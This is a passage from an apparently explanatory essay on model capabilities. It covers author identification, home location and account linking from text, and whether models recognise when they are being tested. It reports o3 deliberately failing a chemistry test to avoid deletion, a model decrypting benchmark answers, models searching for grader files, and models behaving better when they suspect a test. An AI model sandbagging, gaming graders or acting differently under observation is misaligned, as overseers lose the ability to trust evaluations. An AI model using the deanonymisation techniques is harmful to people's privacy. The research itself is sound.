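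A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the system apparently named nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. In another test on Hacker News users, each attempt cost $1 to $4. According to the paper, such work could take an investigator hours, but the researchers didn't time anyone doing it.

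### Recognising an author from one text

Piper, whose beach photograph helped make o3 famous, later tried a similar experiment with prose. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. A friend got the same answer from Opus 4.7 on another computer, so the model probably didn't rely on information from Piper's account. It needed about 500 words to identify Piper from a draft of a fantasy novel.

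Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle found the amount of text required varied even more, from 124 words of a eulogy to 1,441 words of another unpublished piece. In *claude knows who you are*, a blogger reports that Opus 4.7 recognised another blogger from the opening of a public post, but not from much shorter extracts.

Opus 4.7 failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little. For one of them, it named two other members of the same chat group, which suggests that it had detected the group's shared style. One reader wondered whether the model favoured Piper because Piper is known for asking models to guess authors.

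A much larger test makes that explanation unlikely to be sufficient. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so models could not have memorised the answers. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. The figure was 49 per cent for Opus 5.5, 38 for Gemini 4 Argon, 22 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

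Success at naming an author depended mostly on how much that author had already published. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the author of new Reddit comments and new fiction. Goodreads is a site where readers rate books.

| Author | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% |
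| Fiction writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction writer with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

Desai and colleagues also had models rate how familiar they were with each name. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as unknown, and for 76 per cent of those by people it rated as most familiar. Learning how one person writes is little help in recognising another, whereas a model locating photographs can use what it has learned about Galician signposts on every road in Galicia.

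The models appear to combine clues from subject and style. In a test on 34 recent papers about language technology, Opus 5.5 named at least one co-author for 12 per cent of the papers when given only five keywords, 53 per cent when given the title and abstract, and 76 per cent when given the full text. The comparison is not exact, because for the first two figures the model was asked who works on the topic, not who wrote the paper. Strong cues such as self-citation also helped. Fable 5.2 identified 80 per cent of journal reviewers who cited their own work, but also 17 per cent of those who didn't.

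Average accuracy understates the risk, because the model's more confident answers were more likely to be right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it gave its answer at least a 25 per cent chance. It was poorly calibrated but underconfident, with an average confidence of 17 per cent and an accuracy of 27 per cent.

Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31 per cent of the Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at the highest.

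### Twitter users' homes

In the same September 2026 study as its photograph test, Anthropic tested whether models could find people's homes from their posts. It used GeoText, a collection of American tweets from 2010 tagged with the sender's coordinates. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small area where they tweeted most, and kept the 1,697 users in its test group who had a home by this definition. The models read one week of each user's posts, with all usernames replaced, and could search the web.

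| Model or method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York | 727 km |

Sonnet 5's median error was only 1.6 times Mythos Preview's, compared with about ten times in the photograph test. Anthropic takes this narrow gap as a sign that many models now have the necessary skills. It also suspects that its privacy restrictions, which limited searches and included an instruction not to identify users, made the best models less accurate. The posts may be another limit. Even when a model finds the right city, a week of remarks about school and television may not reveal the neighbourhood, and large cities are tens of kilometres across.

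The most precise results came mainly from strong cues. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8 per cent, within 1 km of home. By Anthropic's count, 95 of them had mentioned something explicit, such as a street or a university hall, and the placements of another 23 were mostly lucky guesses. The models located the other 17, or 1 per cent of all users, from weak cues such as dialect, slang, local broadcasts and sports teams. Weak cues are probably more useful for identifying someone's city than their street.

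Because GeoText has been public since 2010, the models could have remembered the answers. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. The models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, compared with 677 km for always guessing New York, so they evidently hadn't memorised which pseudonym belonged where. This check would miss a model that recognised the wording of a tweet and recalled its coordinates. A test on posts written after the models' training would rule that out.

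Earlier programs were much less accurate on the same collection. *Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2018) lists a median error of 389 km for the best system that used only text. One that also used time zones and records of who mentioned whom reached 32 km. Those systems predicted a slightly different target, the place where a user sent their first tweet with coordinates. This difference can hardly explain a drop from 389 to 20 km, though web search may account for part of it.

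### A simulated account-linking test

Anthropic also measured how well models link accounts, using invented people. A model wrote the posts of two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The 200 tasks varied in the number of accounts and the amount of evidence connecting them. Mythos Preview scored best at every level of difficulty. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the characters were more careful.

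Inventing the people provides known right answers without exposing anyone. However, Anthropic says the posts contain repetitive and artificial phrasing, and treats the scores only as a guide to how the models compare. The phrasing could make linking a character's accounts easier than in real life if those accounts share the same odd phrases, or harder if the generator gave every character similar ones.

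The time saved is easier to interpret. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

### What a fair human comparison would need

Without independent human scores, nobody can say when models pass human experts at any of these abilities. A fair test of finding homes would give models and experienced investigators the same search tools and the same recent posts, from volunteers who had supplied their true locations. The organisers would record each investigator's score and time. Untrained people would also take the test, to show how widely human ability varies.

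A test of linking accounts should also include some people who have no matching account and deduct points for wrong names, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

Choosing which experts to compare with models is harder for recognising authors. A close colleague might identify someone's review more reliably than any model, but no colleague knows the writing of all 3,342 reviewers. A model could therefore outperform every individual on the full set and still do worse on each review than someone who knows the reviewer well. Forecasters would have to specify whether they are comparing models with a colleague, a forensic linguist or a group of people who know the field.

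A forecaster should also track cost per correct answer separately from accuracy. In 2023, GPT-4 already cost far less per correct answer than Staab and colleagues' labellers.

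## Can models tell when they are being tested, and could other domains have predicted it?

Leading models can tell many safety tests from real use, and by late 2026 one of the newest raised the possibility that it was being tested in almost every alignment evaluation it took. In the best-known comparison, from 2025, people were still better than models at telling tests from real use. Forecasters had good reason to expect this ability from results with photographs and scans, but those results were little help in predicting when it would arrive.

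*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two kinds of test that this ability weakens. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, and a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as lie to a user, and a model that recognises the test could behave better than usual.

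Awareness of being tested can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers.

### What gives a test away

Suppose an AI agent has to tidy the files of a firm called Acme Logistics. The folder holds only eight files, and one contains an unprotected password for the payroll system. None of these cues proves that the agent is being tested, because some real firms have bland names, small folders or careless staff. But suppose the three cues are independent and are 2, 4 and 5 times as likely in a test as in real use. Together they multiply the odds of a test by 40. A model that initially put the probability of a test at 5 per cent would raise it to about 68 per cent.

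The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found giveaways of this kind in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by simulating its user and computer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that the testing model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned results that looked obviously fake, or didn't write like a real user.

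The researchers rebuilt the set-up to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They took tasks from their own colleagues' Claude Code sessions, ran them in the simulation, and showed models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. The best model picked out the simulation 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. Because each comparison pairs a simulated session with a real one, this share also estimates the AUC, which is about 0.62 for the best model.

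Models did much better when the simulated task was a real safety test that gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. They often noted that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary programming work. Testers can replace a fake-looking tool result, but they can't easily remove the high stakes from a test of how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

### People against models on 1,000 transcripts

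In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked people and models to tell tests from real use. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, and the people reached 0.92. If the noise follows a bell curve, those figures correspond to a d′ of 1.3 and 2.0, so the people were using the equivalent of about twice as many independent cues. The paper describes its human baseline as simple, and that baseline doesn't show how well the best people could do.

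*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 mostly newer transcripts, but did not test people. The newest model in each of the three closed-model families scored highest in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and OpenAI's newest 0.83.

The 0.89 can't be compared directly with the people's 0.92 because the transcripts were different. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the first set but only 0.76 on the second. On the second set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ was about 0.6 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Adding 0.6 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's d′ on the first set gives an AUC of about 0.92, the same as the people's. By this rough estimate, the best models of early 2026 were about level with the human baseline, and later ones have probably passed it. The estimate assumes that the improvement would be the same on both sets, which nobody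 has checked.

Test design also affects the scores. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08. They also found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. A test that mixes transcripts from Claude and other models therefore partly measures whether a model can recognise Claude's style, a shortcut like the marks hospitals print on X-rays.

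The mix of conversations in the dataset provides another shortcut. Chats made up 76 per cent of the 413 tests but only 56 per cent of the 333 real transcripts, and the rest were sessions in which a model worked as an agent. A judge could score about 0.60 without reading the transcripts, by calling every chat a test and every agent session real.

### Does the ability grow with model size?

If evaluation awareness rose steadily with size, developers could predict it from small models before training a large one. Researchers have looked for such a trend in open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. They record a model's internal activations while it reads prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest real use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then check how well that direction separates new test prompts from new real-use prompts. The resulting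 AUC is based on the model's internal state instead of its answers.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They reported that the signal grows with model size along a smooth curve, and proposed using the curve for forecasts. But they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because they suspected it had been trained on test data. Qwen's signal did not grow with size. They also used each model's best layer, which slightly favours large models because they have more layers to choose from.

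A second study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), tested more sizes within each family. It examined 11 models, including Qwen models, and also asked them directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or real use. Half came from tests, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. The table shows nine of the models.

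| Model | Parameters | Internal signal (AUC) | Stated answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

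With 400 prompts, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.025, so some of the variation among the Qwen models could be chance, but the fall in Gemma could not. The internal signal poorly predicted what models answered. The small Llama model had the strongest signal but answered no better than chance, although 40 per cent of its answers were unreadable and were excluded.

Both studies may have measured sensitivity to a prompt's layout rather than awareness of being tested. Test prompts often have a distinctive layout, such as a question with lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated layout from context by rewriting prompts in each other's formats, and found that the usual internal measurements mostly followed the layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a method that varies the two separately does find a real signal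 of context. Until someone uses that method to repeat the comparison across model sizes, neither the smooth curve nor its refutation is a sound basis for a forecast.

The trend among leading models is clearer, since the newer closed models in Li and colleagues' test did better than the older ones. Chinese models may have improved even faster. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

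### Suspecting a test, being right and acting on it

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model suspected a test during tests, not how accurately it distinguished tests from real work. If it also suspected a test in 96 per cent of its real work, its suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would be no evidence of a test. If it did so in 5 per cent of its real work, the ratio would be about 19. Even then, if only one session in 1,000 were a test, about 98 per cent of its suspicions would be wrong. Considering that a session might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often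 mentioned a possible test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

Models that talk about tests less can be better at recognising them. With reasoning switched on, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17 per cent of Souly and colleagues' scenarios, compared with 36 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked directly whether a scenario was a test, the preview was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 in some comparisons. O'Brien cites a similar result from AISI's tests. Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

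Anthropic has therefore begun to look inside its models for awareness that they don't put into words. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the choices changed. The score would be the same whether a model became more careful or more reckless.

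Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested can directly measure how that belief affects its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding awareness made it rarer. This is expected if models behave better when they think someone is watching.

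In November 2026, peralice ran a small test using a task that tempted models to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding a line saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53. The test covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

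*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports what looks like the opposite. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the purpose of the test did, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false.

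The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line not only mentioned a test but also said that it measured behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose. Knowing what a tester wants may matter more than knowing that there is a tester, and an AUC for distinguishing tests from real use doesn't measure the former.

### Where the comparison with photographs and scans holds

A test contains many weak cues, as a road in Galicia does, and nobody seems to have deliberately trained models to use them. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about AI tests. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter out text about specific tests and oversight methods. Training two otherwise identical models, one with that text and one without it, would show how much of the ability to recognize tests comes from the text.

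Some evaluation awareness probably comes from later training. Hobbhahn reports that it rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for work that a grader approves. Some of those models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would approve. Such training can reward a model for noticing how it is graded, but most of it doesn't reward locating photographs, so evaluation awareness could grow faster than that skill.

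Researchers were also slow to measure both abilities. Li and colleagues trace the first sign of evaluation awareness to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus suggested during a retrieval task that someone had inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to check its attention. They call Needham and colleagues' 2025 study the first systematic measurement. By contrast, researchers had measured models' ability to locate photos before the public noticed it.

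Photo location could have given only limited warning, because Claude 3 Opus remarked that it might be being tested before anyone had published strong evidence that general models could locate photographs precisely. Medical imaging gave an earlier hint. By 2022, networks had inferred patients' race from X-rays, and a forecaster could have concluded from this that models might also detect whether an input was a test without being asked to.

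### Where it breaks down

Testers can redesign their tests when models learn to recognise them, whereas Spain's signposts don't change in response to models. AISI's improved simulation gave the same models weaker evidence. If a tester replayed real sessions exactly, every cue would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and no model, however capable, could do better than chance. OpenAI has tried something close to this by having a new model write the last reply in real conversations. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced nine messages. The cap on sensitivity therefore depends on the testers' skill as well as on the models, and it can fall as well as rise.

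The right answer is also less clear here than when it is a pair of coordinates. Some tests consist of real work, such as fixing bugs from actual software projects. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind such transcripts, it almost never classified them as tests, but it almost always did when they asked where the transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, since someone once needed the bug fixed and the bug was later used to grade a model. The same difficulty arises when a person gives a new chatbot a riddle to see how clever it is.

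Nobody ranks people at this task either, and few have practised sorting transcripts. People who design tests would presumably do best. The 0.92 is therefore one point in a human range whose top and bottom are unknown. A model that scored higher would have passed humans in the narrow sense, but this would be weaker evidence of surpassing the best humans than beating a GeoGuessr champion.

The most troubling difference is that a model may not report what it infers. A model that places a photograph in Galicia has no obvious reason to answer Portugal, but one that recognises a test might have a reason to deny it. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer honestly when asked if they are being tested. A model can also fail to mention its awareness without any deception, just as its explanation of a photograph can leave out cues it used. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 often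 showed evaluation awareness but did not always verbalise it. A low score could therefore mean that the model missed the cues, never mentioned them or hid what it had inferred.

### What forecasters can borrow

Testers can avoid repeating the delay with photographs by measuring each model before its release. Waiting for a visible incident would be risky because the ability can change from one release to the next. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

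Elicitation matters as much here as it does with photographs. Poorly chosen questions can lower a model's AUC by 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 by which OpenAI's newest model beat its oldest in Li and colleagues' test. A tester who used one fixed set of questions could wrongly conclude that a model can't tell when it is being tested.

A graded score on both tests and real sessions is also more informative than a count of how often models mention a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although it had become better at recognising them. Only real sessions reveal false alarms, but they are hard for outsiders to obtain, so Li and colleagues relied on conversations that users had made public.

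The dates of progress in other domains can't be used to predict when models will recognise tests. In photo location, PIGEON gave an early sign of what general models would later do, but no specialist program for spotting tests has done the same. Nobody has measured how well beginners or champions spot tests, so we also can't count the years between those two levels. And because testers keep changing the cues, a forecast of when models will recognise 95 per cent of tests is meaningless unless it specifies the tests and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

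A fixed set of transcripts would make the forecast precise, but it would slowly stop representing the tests that developers use, and models could learn it if it leaked. Testers could keep one private set unchanged to track the models, and add a new set each year to track their own progress at making tests realistic. If scores rise on the old set but stay level from one new set to the next, tests are becoming more realistic about as fast as models are getting better at recognizing them.
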